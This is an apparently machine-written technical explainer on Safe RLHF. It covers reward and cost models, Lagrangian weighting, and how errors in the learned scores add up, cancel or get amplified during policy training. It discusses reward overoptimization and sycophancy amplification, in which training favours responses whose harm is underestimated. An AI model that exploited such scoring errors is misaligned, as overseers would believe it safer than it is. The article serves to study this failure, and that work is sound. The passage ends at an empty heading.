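# How model errors spread when a policy is trained on a learned reward minus a learned cost

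## How training on a learned reward minus a learned cost works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a separate network learns from those comparisons to score responses, and further training shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Some methods use two scoring networks, one for helpfulness and one for harm, and train the language model to raise the helpfulness score minus a weighted harm score. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for language models, with a weight that is adjusted during training to keep average harm below a limit. Both scores are estimates, and training favours responses whose helpfulness is overestimated or whose harm is underestimated.

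### Comparisons, scores and policies

A language model takes a prompt x and writes a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so researchers also call the language model a policy. RLHF usually starts from a model already trained to imitate good example answers, called the reference policy, π_ref.

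Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. To get from choices to scores, developers assume that each response has a true value r and that the annotator perceives it with some random noise on top. The usual choice of noise gives the Bradley-Terry model. It belongs to a family of choice models that, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) recount in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, researchers first used for perception experiments and for people's choice of urban transport:

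P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal values are equally likely to be chosen. A response whose value is one point higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose value is three points higher wins 95%. The reward model is a network that outputs a single number, r̂, for each response, and it is trained to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

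The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to the score of every response leaves its predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine where zero is on the scale. Zeng and colleagues note that the data determine a unique reward function only if the value of some reference response is already known. This hardly matters for helpfulness, but a limit on harm needs a fixed point on the scale.

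In the last stage the policy writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones a little more likely at each step. The quantity to maximize is

average r̂ − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models of that name, reports that the penalty makes training more stable and reduces the number of responses that get a high score from the reward model but a low one from human evaluators.

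The best policy for this objective is proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β), so the KL coefficient β sets how much a difference in score matters. One extra point multiplies a response's relative odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. PPO only approximates this policy, because computing it exactly would require scoring every possible response.

### Separate labels and separate losses

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. If a user asks for help in becoming a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of *Safe RLHF*, therefore had crowdworkers judge the two qualities separately. The workers first marked each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe, counting a pair as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and financial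 crime. They then ranked responses to the same prompt for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. Workers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, where y_w is the more helpful response of a pair and y_l the less helpful one:

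L_R = −average of log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l))

The cost model produces a harm score ĉ, and its loss has an extra part:

L_C = −average of log σ(ĉ(y_w) − ĉ(y_l)) − average of [log σ(s_w · ĉ(y_w)) + log σ(s_l · ĉ(y_l))]

Here y_w is the more *harmful* response of the pair, and s is +1 for a response that workers marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. The comparison term ranks responses by harm. The label term shrinks when unsafe responses get positive costs and safe ones get negative costs. Dai and colleagues interpret the label term as further comparisons, each against an imaginary response that has a cost of zero and lies on the border between safe and unsafe.

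When the team trained a cost model on comparisons alone, it correctly classified only 55.4% of responses as safe or unsafe. They could find no cost value to use as the zero point, because none separated the two groups.

### From a limit on every response to a limit on the average

The original goal in Safe RLHF was the highest average r̂ subject to ĉ ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. Standard reinforcement learning works with averages and has no straightforward way to guarantee something about each response a policy might write. Dai and colleagues therefore relaxed the problem:

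maximize average r̂, subject to average ĉ ≤ τ

They set the threshold τ to 0 in their first round of training and to −3 in the next two. A lower threshold leaves a margin, but only on the average cost. Nine responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 average −3, so a policy that gave a clearly harmful answer one time in ten could still meet the stricter limit.

The Lagrangian method, a standard tool for optimization under constraints, turns the problem into a contest over one expression:

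average r̂ − λ · (average ĉ − τ)

Training alternates between updating the policy to increase this expression and updating the multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, to decrease it. Since λτ is the same for all responses, the policy update amounts to raising the combined score r̂ − λĉ. When average cost is above τ, a larger λ makes the expression smaller, so λ goes up, and when average cost is below τ, λ goes down.

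Nobody can compute the policy's average cost exactly, so Safe RLHF keeps a moving average of the cost model's outputs during training and plugs it into

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · (moving average of ĉ − τ)

Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. The step size α was 0.04 in the later rounds. If λ is 1 and the moving average is two points over the threshold, ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes about 1.08. One such step changes λ only slightly, but λ keeps rising for as long as the average stays above the threshold.

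That accumulation can make both λ and the cost oscillate, because λ responds to the running total of past violations and so lags behind the current cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, studied multipliers of this kind, which behave like integral controllers, in simulated control tasks. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, adapted the scheme to models that take images as well as text. They found that plain updates of λ could make the model collapse, so they capped λ. In the run they describe, λ climbed quickly to the cap and stayed there while unsafe responses became rarer, then oscillated with the cost near the threshold, and finally declined to zero.

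A large λ changes the balance between helpfulness and harm, but it also inflates the combined score and therefore the size of every policy update. Safe RLHF cancels this inflation by dividing the policy's loss by 1 + λ. The reward then has weight 1/(1 + λ) and the cost has weight λ/(1 + λ), so the weights always sum to one. At λ = 1 each weight is 1/2, and at λ = 9 the reward's weight is 1/10 and the cost's is 9/10.

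The conference version applies the KL penalty to both the reward and the cost with coefficient β, so dividing by 1 + λ leaves the penalty with weight β for any λ. Relative to the undivided score r̂ − λĉ, however, the coefficient is β(1 + λ), so the pull towards the reference policy strengthens as λ grows. Dai and colleagues used β/2 in each place in the 2023 version, which gives half that pull.

### The best policy at a fixed weight

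Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, state the same constrained problem with a KL coefficient β that does not depend on λ. They prove that, for any fixed λ, the best policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r̂(x, y) − λĉ(x, y))/β)

They also prove that the average learned cost under this policy never rises as λ increases, so a simple search that raises or lowers λ can find the right value. Replacing β with β(1 + λ) adapts the formula to the conference version of Safe RLHF.

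To illustrate the formula, suppose a user asks how to open a locked front door without a key, and the model has only three possible responses. Let β = 1.

| Response | π_ref | r̂ | ĉ | r̂ − 0.25ĉ | Probability at λ = 0.25 | r̂ − ĉ | Probability at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full guide to picking any lock | 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 2.50 | 67% | 1 | 15% |
| B: advice for a locked-out resident | 0.30 | 2 | −1 | 2.25 | 31% | 3 | 68% |
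| C: refusal | 0.20 | −1 | −3 | −0.25 | 2% | 2 | 17% |

At λ = 0.25, the guide has the highest combined score, and the policy gives it two times out of three. The average cost is 0.98, which is above the threshold of zero, so λ rises. At λ = 1, the advice has the highest combined score and the average cost is −0.87, so λ falls. λ is in equilibrium near 0.63, where the average cost is zero.

At that point the policy still gives response A, which has a positive cost, about 38% of the time. The low costs of the other two responses offset that cost, so the average cost meets the constraint exactly.

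Even here, the scaling of the KL penalty changes the result. Replacing β with β(1 + λ), as in the conference version, raises response A's probability at λ = 1 from 15% to 30%.

### What the first experiments found

Dai and colleagues ran three successive rounds of the whole procedure, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human raters also found the final model more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale, which converts wins in pairwise comparisons into a rating.

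The large fall in harmful responses cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone, because the experiment did not separate its effect from those of other changes across the rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers (red-teaming) and added the successful attacks to the prompt set, which held 464 red-team prompts in the second round and 636 in the third. They also collected fresh labels and retrained both scoring models each round, and lowered the threshold after the first.

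A second experiment compared Safe RLHF, which adapts the multiplier during training, with policies trained on r̂ − νĉ at a fixed weight ν of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The measure was each policy's win rate against Alpaca-7B, as judged by GPT-4. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adaptive multiplier.

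The formula for the best policy depends on the value of λ but not on how training arrived at that value. If training reached the ideal policy, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would do equally well, provided the KL penalty had the same strength. The advantage that Dai and colleagues measured for the adaptive method could therefore come from the gaps between the seven fixed weights they tried, or from the path that an imperfect training run takes. Either way, the adaptive method is useful in practice because nobody has to guess the weight in advance. The results of Ji and colleagues fit this reading. With fixed weights, the win rates of their image-and-text model depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. With the adaptive rule, win rates ended near 70% for both helpfulness and safety, whatever the starting value of λ.

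### Switching between scores instead of subtracting

In *Llama 2*, Meta's researchers switched between a helpfulness score and a safety score instead of subtracting a learned cost from a learned reward. Their safety model gives higher scores to safer responses. They used the safety score as the reward if developers had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise they used the helpfulness score. They then rescaled the chosen score and applied the usual KL penalty.

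Under this rule only one of the two scores counts for each response, so extra helpfulness cannot compensate for a safety score under 0.15. The switch between scores is the weak point, because at the 0.15 cutoff the safety model flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's test set. Of the responses it did flag, 89% were unsafe. If the model misses an unsafe response to an untagged prompt, that response is judged on helpfulness alone. Subtraction has no such cutoff, and an error in either score changes the combined score of every response unless λ is zero.

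### Overoptimization and two kinds of uncertainty

Overoptimization is training a policy against a learned reward past the point where the true reward peaks. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe this as the regime where raising the learned reward lowers the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model, the gold model, in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices and then optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising.

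More comparisons delay the turning point, but with diminishing returns. In the idealized model that Aouad and colleagues analyse, the KL divergence a developer can usefully allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a hundredfold increase in data adds only about 4.6 to it. Dai and colleagues searched manually for a checkpoint with enough training but not too much. They examined checkpoints from different stages of a run, using human ratings on a small test set and scores from models trained on data from all three rounds.

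Any claim that a policy's average cost is below the limit is subject to two kinds of uncertainty. Sampling uncertainty comes from scoring only finitely many responses. If the costs of individual responses have a standard deviation of 5, their average has a standard error of 0.5 over 100 independent responses and 0.05 over 10,000. Model uncertainty is about whether the cost model's scores are correct. If the model scores the policy's responses one point too low on average, the estimated average cost will still be about one point too low with 10,000 responses.

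Guarantees in this field do not always cover both sampling uncertainty and model uncertainty. Chittepu and colleagues, for instance, prove a bound on the error in λ when they estimate it from a limited set of prompts and responses, but they take the reward and cost models as fixed, so the bound does not account for uncertainty in those models.

The moving average used to adjust λ has the same limitation, because it averages ĉ rather than the true cost c. The policy is also trained to maximize r̂ − λĉ rather than r − λc. How do errors in r̂ and ĉ affect helpfulness and harm?

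## Errors in the reward model and in the cost model

The reward error of a response is its learned score minus its true value, e_r = r̂ − r, and the cost error is e_c = ĉ − c. A positive reward error makes a response look more helpful than it is, and a negative cost error makes it look less harmful than it is. Across responses, the two errors have standard deviations σ_r and σ_c and correlation ρ. Nobody can observe r or c, so developers check the models against human choices. This check detects some kinds of error much better than others, and only some kinds can be corrected with more data.

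### Noisy labels

In Safe RLHF, workers agreed with each other only 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, which limits how accurate any model can appear when it is scored against their labels. If a share p of workers would pick the more popular response in a pair, two workers chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 69% when p is 81%, and if p varies from pair to pair, its average must be lower than 81%. A model that always predicted the majority choice would therefore match a single worker's label at most 81% of the time for helpfulness and, by the same calculation, at most 79% for safety.

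Dai and colleagues report ranking accuracies not far below these ceilings. Ranking accuracy is the share of test pairs that a model orders the same way the workers did.

| Test accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

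The last column shows separate models that the team trained and tested on balanced data from all three rounds. If each test label comes from a single worker, and workers disagree at the measured rate, that disagreement accounts for at least 19 of the reward model's 22 to 24 points of apparent error.

The prompts, responses and labels changed from round to round, so the columns do not show performance on one fixed test. Classification accuracy fell from 95.62% to 84.54% when the team added red-team prompts, after a round of training had made plainly harmful answers rarer. The drop may reflect a worse second cost model or a harder test.

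A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a model misses unsafe responses or flags safe ones. If 20 of 100 test responses are unsafe, a model that classifies 85 correctly could have missed 15 of the unsafe ones, or it could have caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 15 safe ones.

More labels average out random disagreement, which the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for, but they do not remove a bias that most workers share or that the labelling process builds in. Dai and colleagues hired only workers who matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time on a test, and accepted a batch of labels only if the researchers agreed with at least 90% of a sample from it. They acknowledge that insisting on full agreement could have introduced the researchers' own biases. Approving a label was probably a looser test than judging the pair from scratch, since two workers who each matched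 the researchers on 90% of pairs would match each other on at least 80%.

### Too few comparisons

Even with unbiased labels, a model trained on a limited number of comparisons will get some scores wrong. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, give a bound on this error for a constrained problem much like the one in Safe RLHF. They assume that each true value is a weighted sum of d known features of the response. Leaving out constants and a term for the confidence level, the bound on the error in the learned weights is

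(1/γ) · √(d/N), where γ = 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B))

Here N is the number of comparisons and B is the largest absolute value a score can take. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The factor γ reflects how little an annotator's choice reveals when one response is far better than the other, since the better response is almost always chosen whether the gap is five points or six. Raising B from 1 to 3 makes the bound about 43 times as large. This is a worst case, and Latham and Moharrami caution that the bound does not automatically apply to neural reward models whose features are learned along with the weights.

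Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, measured how much reward models trained on the same data differ. They trained a reward model on about 50,000 comparisons, starting from Google's small language model Gemma-2B, then froze the network and trained ten separate output layers, or heads, on top of it. On each of four test sets, the ten heads' scores for the same response had an average variance above 4, so they typically differed from their mean by about two points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that is two points better wins 88% of comparisons. (The largest variance is 14 according to the text and close to 10 according to a figure caption.) They attribute the spread to the small dataset and to the randomness of training, which usually stops after one or two passes over the data.

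Some of this spread may be harmless, because two heads' scores can differ by a constant and still give the same gap between any two responses. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, describes how such constants inflate the measured spread, and uses a training penalty that centres the scores on zero. Banerjee and Gopalan did not centre their scores, but they did check the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, and that gap also varied across heads.

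The spread across the ten heads also understates the error, because all of them use the same frozen features and learned from the same comparisons. A mistake that comes from either is shared by every head and adds nothing to the variance. The paper's theory leaves out these mistakes too, because it treats each learned score as the true value plus independent, zero-mean noise.

The disagreement carried over to the policies. Banerjee and Gopalan trained copies of GPT-2, a small, old language model, against the individual heads and graded the results with a larger reward model. The untrained model averaged 0.19. Ordinary PPO raised the average to 0.34, with a variance of 0.06 across policies. If those results are roughly bell-shaped, about a quarter of the trained policies scored below the untrained model's average. A variant that restrained the policy more where the heads disagreed reduced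 the variance to 0.012, but its average was only 0.22.

### Features that merely correlate with quality

A model can predict labels well from a feature that has no bearing on quality, as long as the feature and the labels are correlated in the training data. Adding data in which the feature does not predict the label helps, but adding more data of the same kind does not, because the feature predicts the labels there too. Latham and Moharrami similarly note that, in their bound, the error that results when the true values do not fit the assumed form need not vanish as comparisons accumulate.

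The best recent evidence concerns guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe prompts to a deployed language model or unsafe responses from it. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested several on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard, one of the most accurate guard models on ordinary tests, classified 77% of these prompts as safe. In about 30% of cases, the user's prompt also distorted WildGuard's verdict on the response.

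Lek and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards any feature that separates safe from unsafe text. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, learns to reconstruct the text under each label and picks the label under which it does this better. It passed 88% of the harmless prompts, and the prompt distorted 6% of its verdicts. The objective cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama Guard 3, which was trained conventionally, passed 95% of the harmless prompts, although it was worse than WildGuard at separating safe from unsafe text on the other tests.

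A cost model trained on safe and unsafe labels can make the same kind of error in both directions. It can give a high cost to a harmless response that has the misleading feature, and a low cost to a harmful response that lacks it.

### Scores on the wrong scale

Suppose the reward model doubles every difference in reward between responses. Every response keeps its rank, so ranking accuracy does not change. But a pair with a true gap of one point now has a gap of two, which raises the predicted win rate from 73% to 88%. In the combined score r̂ − λĉ, helpfulness counts for twice as much as it should at any given λ.

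Researchers measure calibration by grouping a model's predictions by their stated probability, comparing each group's average with how often the event happened, and averaging the gaps. *SWE-RM* (2025), on reward models for software-engineering agents, explains that a reward model adds no systematic bias to the average policy update if every score matches the actual chance of success, so that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance. Otherwise, the gap at each score multiplies the update for the responses that receive it.

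Measured calibration varies widely. *RewardUQ* reports calibration errors below 10% on RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, but only after discarding settings with an error above 5% on validation data. On the same test set, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports errors of 26.7% for an untuned 32-billion-parameter model, and 10.6% and 5.2% for two versions trained to output probabilities of quality ratings. These three errors are for sorting responses into bad, normal and good, so they are not directly comparable with the errors for pairs in *RewardUQ*.

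Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, compared calibration with accuracy for the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The two were strongly but not perfectly correlated, and the correlation was among the strongest for safety questions and among the weakest for mathematics. High accuracy is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that a reward model's scale is well calibrated.

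Guard models tend to be overconfident. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on several test sets and found calibration errors of 9.4% to 30.9% on the Safe RLHF set. Newer models have the problem too, with average errors of 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard and 13.8% for Qwen3Guard across the test sets of Lek and colleagues. None of these models is a cost model trained with the Safe RLHF loss, so the figures indicate only what size of error is plausible for one.

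More data corrects the scale if annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and nothing else in training distorts the scores. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues introduced such a distortion from the second round on by adding a small penalty on squared scores to both losses, which pulls scores towards zero. A cost of −3 may therefore have meant something different in round two than in round one. If a scale is uniformly too wide or too narrow, developers can correct it without changing the ranking by dividing all scores by a constant fitted on held-out labels. Liu and colleagues found that this improved the calibration of guard models on responses.

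### Responses unlike the training data

A correction fitted on one set of responses may fail on another. Liu and colleagues compared guard models on responses written by ten different language models. The calibration error of Llama-Guard, Meta's first guard model, was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. Another guard model's error ranged from 3.0% to 30.1%.

In RLHF, the policy's responses change throughout training. In Latham and Moharrami's bound, the possible error for a response depends on how much the training comparisons vary along its features. If one feature has a hundredth of the variance of another, the model needs a hundred times as many comparisons to score it equally well. If the feature never varies in the data, no number of comparisons is enough. More data therefore helps only if it includes the kinds of response the policy is moving towards.

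Dai and colleagues partly met this condition by labelling responses from the latest policy before each round. They also varied the randomness of sampling to make the labelled responses more diverse. Within a round, however, both scoring models stayed fixed while the policy kept changing.

### Why the cost model needs a zero point

Comparisons do not determine where zero lies on a scale. Latham and Moharrami point out that this holds separately for each prompt x, because adding an amount b(x) to the scores of all its responses changes no comparison. Collecting more comparisons therefore cannot reveal b(x).

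An offset b(x) in the reward, the same for every response to a prompt, does not change the best policy. Adding it to r̂ multiplies the weight exp((r̂ − λĉ)/β) of each response by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are converted to probabilities. An offset in the cost also cancels while λ is fixed, but it changes the average cost, which training compares with the threshold.

In the example of the locked front door, the policy's average cost at λ = 1 was −0.87, below the threshold of zero. If the cost of all three responses rises by one point, their probabilities stay the same, but the average cost becomes 0.13. The policy now violates the constraint, so training would raise λ instead of lowering it. With many prompts, the average cost moves by the average of b(x). Offsets of +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half cancel out, but not if the mix of prompts changes.

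Safe RLHF gets its zero point from the workers' safe and unsafe labels. Suppose that workers would mark a certain response unsafe with probability q. The label term in the cost model's loss is then, on average,

−q · log σ(ĉ) − (1 − q) · log σ(−ĉ)

and it is smallest at ĉ = ln(q/(1 − q)). A cost of zero means that workers are evenly split. If the label term were the only one, a cost of −3 would mean that about 5% of workers would call the response unsafe, and a cost of +3 that about 95% would. The comparison term does not affect the choice of b(x), but it does affect the distances between scores. If workers are more consistent when they compare responses than when they label them, or less so, the two terms call for different scales and the model has to compromise.

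The comparisons are still useful. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with the cost model that learned from both kinds of judgement.

More labels give a more precise estimate of where workers separate harmful answers from harmless ones, but they don't show that the workers are right. One of the 14 harm categories in Safe RLHF covers controversial topics and politics. If workers apply it strictly, a balanced answer about a divisive issue gets a positive cost, and labelling more such answers reinforces that score.

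A limit relative to the reference policy needs no zero point. Latham and Moharrami write it as a minimum improvement in the average score. For costs it becomes

average ĉ under π_ref − average ĉ under π ≥ Δ

where Δ is the required reduction. Any b(x) appears in both averages and cancels. In the example of the locked door, the reference policy has an average cost of 0.10, so the policy at λ = 1 reduces the cost by 0.97. After one point is added to every cost, the averages are 1.10 and 0.13, and the reduction is still 0.97.

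A relative limit is a different constraint, as Latham and Moharrami stress, and it can be weak. Workers judged about half of the original model's responses harmful, so a policy could improve on it considerably and still be unsafe. The baseline would also change each round, because Safe RLHF uses the policy from one round as the reference for the next. And a relative limit removes only errors that are the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't help when the cost model underestimates the cost of one response and overestimates the cost of another.

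### Why the two errors may be correlated

Dai and colleagues trained the reward model and the cost model separately, but started both from LLaMA-7B, an early language model from Meta, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. If LLaMA-7B represents two different responses in nearly the same way, both scoring models will have trouble telling them apart. The labels for helpfulness and harm also cover the same question-and-answer pairs, so a kind of response missing from one dataset is missing from the other, and a worker who misreads an answer may get both judgements wrong.

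The reward and cost errors could be positively or negatively correlated. A long, detailed answer might score as both more helpful and more dangerous than it is, which makes both errors positive. A polite, fluent answer might score as more helpful and less harmful than it is, which makes the reward error positive and the cost error negative.

More data could shrink the errors but strengthen the correlation between them. Suppose each error is the sum of a shared part with variance 1 and an independent part with variance 3. The correlation is then 1/4. If nine times as much data cuts the variance of the independent part to 1/3 and leaves the shared part unchanged, the correlation rises to 3/4.

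Latham and Moharrami avoid the issue by proving bounds that hold however the two sets of labels depend on each other, but these bounds cannot become tighter when the dependence is favourable. Dai and colleagues do not report ρ for their models. Estimating it would require a stand-in for the true values, such as one gold model for helpfulness and another for harm.

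## How the two errors add up or cancel at a fixed weight

For each response, the combined score r̂ − λĉ is off by e_r − λe_c. If no reward error is larger than ε_r in either direction and no cost error is larger than ε_c, the combined score is off by at most

ε_r + λε_c

The error reaches this limit when, for example, the reward model overestimates a response's helpfulness by ε_r and the cost model underestimates its harm by ε_c. Latham and Moharrami prove that the same sum limits how much the errors can change the maximum of the Lagrangian at any given λ. If ε_r is 1.2 points, ε_c is 1.0 points and λ is 2, the sum is 3.2 points.

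The KL penalty can reduce this loss because it stops small errors from moving much probability. Latham and Moharrami show that reward errors of at most ε_r add no more than the smaller of 2ε_r and ε_r²/(2β) to the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy. At a fixed λ, their argument also works for the combined score, with ε_r + λε_c in place of ε_r. At β = 0.5, combined errors of up to 0.4 points therefore add at most 0.16 points to the shortfall, while errors of up to 3.2 points could add as much as 6.4.

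### Errors that cancel and errors that add

Few responses come close to the worst case. The typical size of the combined error depends on the correlation ρ between the two errors, and its variance across responses is

σ_r² + λ²σ_c² − 2λρσ_rσ_c

Positive correlation reduces the variance of the combined error because the two errors enter the combined score with opposite signs. Suppose the reward and cost errors have standard deviations σ_r = 0.6 and σ_c = 0.5, and the cost weight is λ = 2. If a long answer looks 0.6 points too helpful and 0.5 points too harmful, its combined score is off by 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.4 points. The error is 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.6 points for a polite answer that looks 0.6 points too helpful and 0.5 points too harmless. Over all responses, the variance is 1.36 for uncorrelated errors (a standard deviation of 1.17 points), 0.76 at ρ = 0.5 (0.87 points) and 1.96 at ρ = −0.5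 (1.40 points).

When the errors are positively correlated, subtracting the cost can make the combined error smaller than the reward error alone. At ρ = 0.5, the variance falls from 0.36 at λ = 0 to 0.27 at λ = 0.6, returns to 0.36 at λ = 1.2 and keeps rising after that. If ρ is zero or negative, every increase in λ increases the variance. But a larger λ also widens the true differences in r − λc, so a larger variance doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking of responses.

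The two errors offset each other only in the combined score. The long answer's learned cost is still 0.5 points too high, and all of that error enters the average cost that training compares with the threshold.

### How training selects for errors

The variance describes responses drawn from the reference policy. Training then shifts probability towards responses with high combined scores, and some of those scores are high because of errors.

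The size of this effect is easy to calculate under strong assumptions. Suppose that, among the reference policy's responses to a prompt, the true values and the errors are jointly Gaussian, and the errors are independent of the true values. Suppose also that training reaches the best policy for its objective, which is proportional to π_ref · exp(s/β), where s = r̂ − λĉ. The result is only an illustration and does not describe any particular trained model.

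Let g be anything that varies from response to response, such as length or cost error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use g to mark responses that endorse a user's false belief. They prove that training on a score s changes the average of g by

Cov(g, exp(s/β)) / average of exp(s/β)

with the covariance and the average both taken under the reference policy. This identity does not require Gaussian scores. When β is large, exp(s/β) is close to 1 + s/β, and the change is approximately Cov(g, s)/β.

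For jointly Gaussian g and s, the change is exactly Cov(g, s)/β at any β. To see why, write μ_g and μ_s for their averages under the reference policy. The logarithm of the average of exp(tg + s/β) is

tμ_g + μ_s/β + ½[t²Var(g) + 2t Cov(g, s)/β + Var(s)/β²]

The slope of this expression at t = 0 is the average of g under the trained policy, which equals μ_g + Cov(g, s)/β.

Now let g be the cost error e_c. Since the errors are independent of the true values, only the error part of s matters, and

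Cov(e_c, s) = Cov(e_c, e_r − λe_c) = ρσ_rσ_c − λσ_c²

If the cost error averages zero under the reference policy, its average under the trained policy is this covariance divided by β. True cost therefore exceeds learned cost by an average of

(λσ_c² − ρσ_rσ_c)/β

The same steps for the reward error show that learned reward exceeds true reward by (σ_r² − λρσ_rσ_c)/β. With the numbers above and β = 0.5, the results are:

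| ρ | True cost minus learned cost | Learned reward minus true reward | Overestimate of the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 1.52 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 2.72 |
| −0.5 | 1.3 | 1.32 | 3.92 |

The last column equals the variance of the combined error divided by β. At ρ = 0, a policy with an average learned cost of zero would have an average true cost of 1.0. On the scale that the safe and unsafe labels define, about 73% of workers would call a response with a cost of 1.0 unsafe.

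The gap can also be negative. At ρ = 0.5 and any λ below 0.6, the policy's true cost is lower than its learned cost. This is because training then selects mainly for reward errors, and responses whose helpfulness is overestimated tend to have their harmfulness overestimated too.

A higher λ makes the policy safer, but it also makes the cost model overestimate that safety by more. Suppose true cost has a standard deviation of 1 across responses. At β = 0.5, each extra unit of λ lowers the average learned cost by (1 + 0.25)/0.5 = 2.5 points but the average true cost by 1/0.5 = 2.0 points, so one fifth of the apparent gain in safety is error.

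That fraction does not depend on β. A stronger KL penalty reduces the true improvement and the false improvement in the same proportion, because the policy moves in the same direction but not as far. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise notes that, for learned rewards in general, the penalty limits the damage from a faulty score but does not repair the score. It adds that some recent training runs for reasoning omit the penalty. In the formula, β would then be zero and the gap would have no limit, so something else, such as early stopping, would have to limit it.

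### A KL penalty that grows with the weight

The gap above grows in proportion to λ because β stays fixed. In Safe RLHF, however, the KL penalty applies to both the reward and the cost, so the effective coefficient grows with λ: it is β(1 + λ) in the conference version and half that in the 2023 version. Substituting the conference version's coefficient into the gap gives

(λσ_c² − ρσ_rσ_c) / (β(1 + λ))

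As λ grows, this approaches σ_c²/β. The limit is twice as high, 2σ_c²/β, in the 2023 version. For uncorrelated errors with σ_c = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the gaps are:

| λ | Fixed KL coefficient β | Conference version, β(1 + λ) | 2023 version, β(1 + λ)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

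The gap levels off because, at very large λ, the reward has little effect and the policy approaches one trained on the cost model alone. In the conference version, that policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(−ĉ/β). Raising λ further barely changes the policy, so the pressure on cost errors stops growing.

The limit can still be high. Dai and colleagues set β to 0.1 in all three rounds and started λ at 1, 0.5 and 1. At λ = 1, the effective coefficient in the 2023 version is 0.1. If their cost errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 and were uncorrelated with the reward errors, the gap would be 2.5 points, which is most of the margin that a threshold of −3 provides. Nobody has measured that standard deviation, and a PPO run may stop well short of the ideal policy, so this estimate shows only that a small β could have a large effect.

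### Rare and extreme errors

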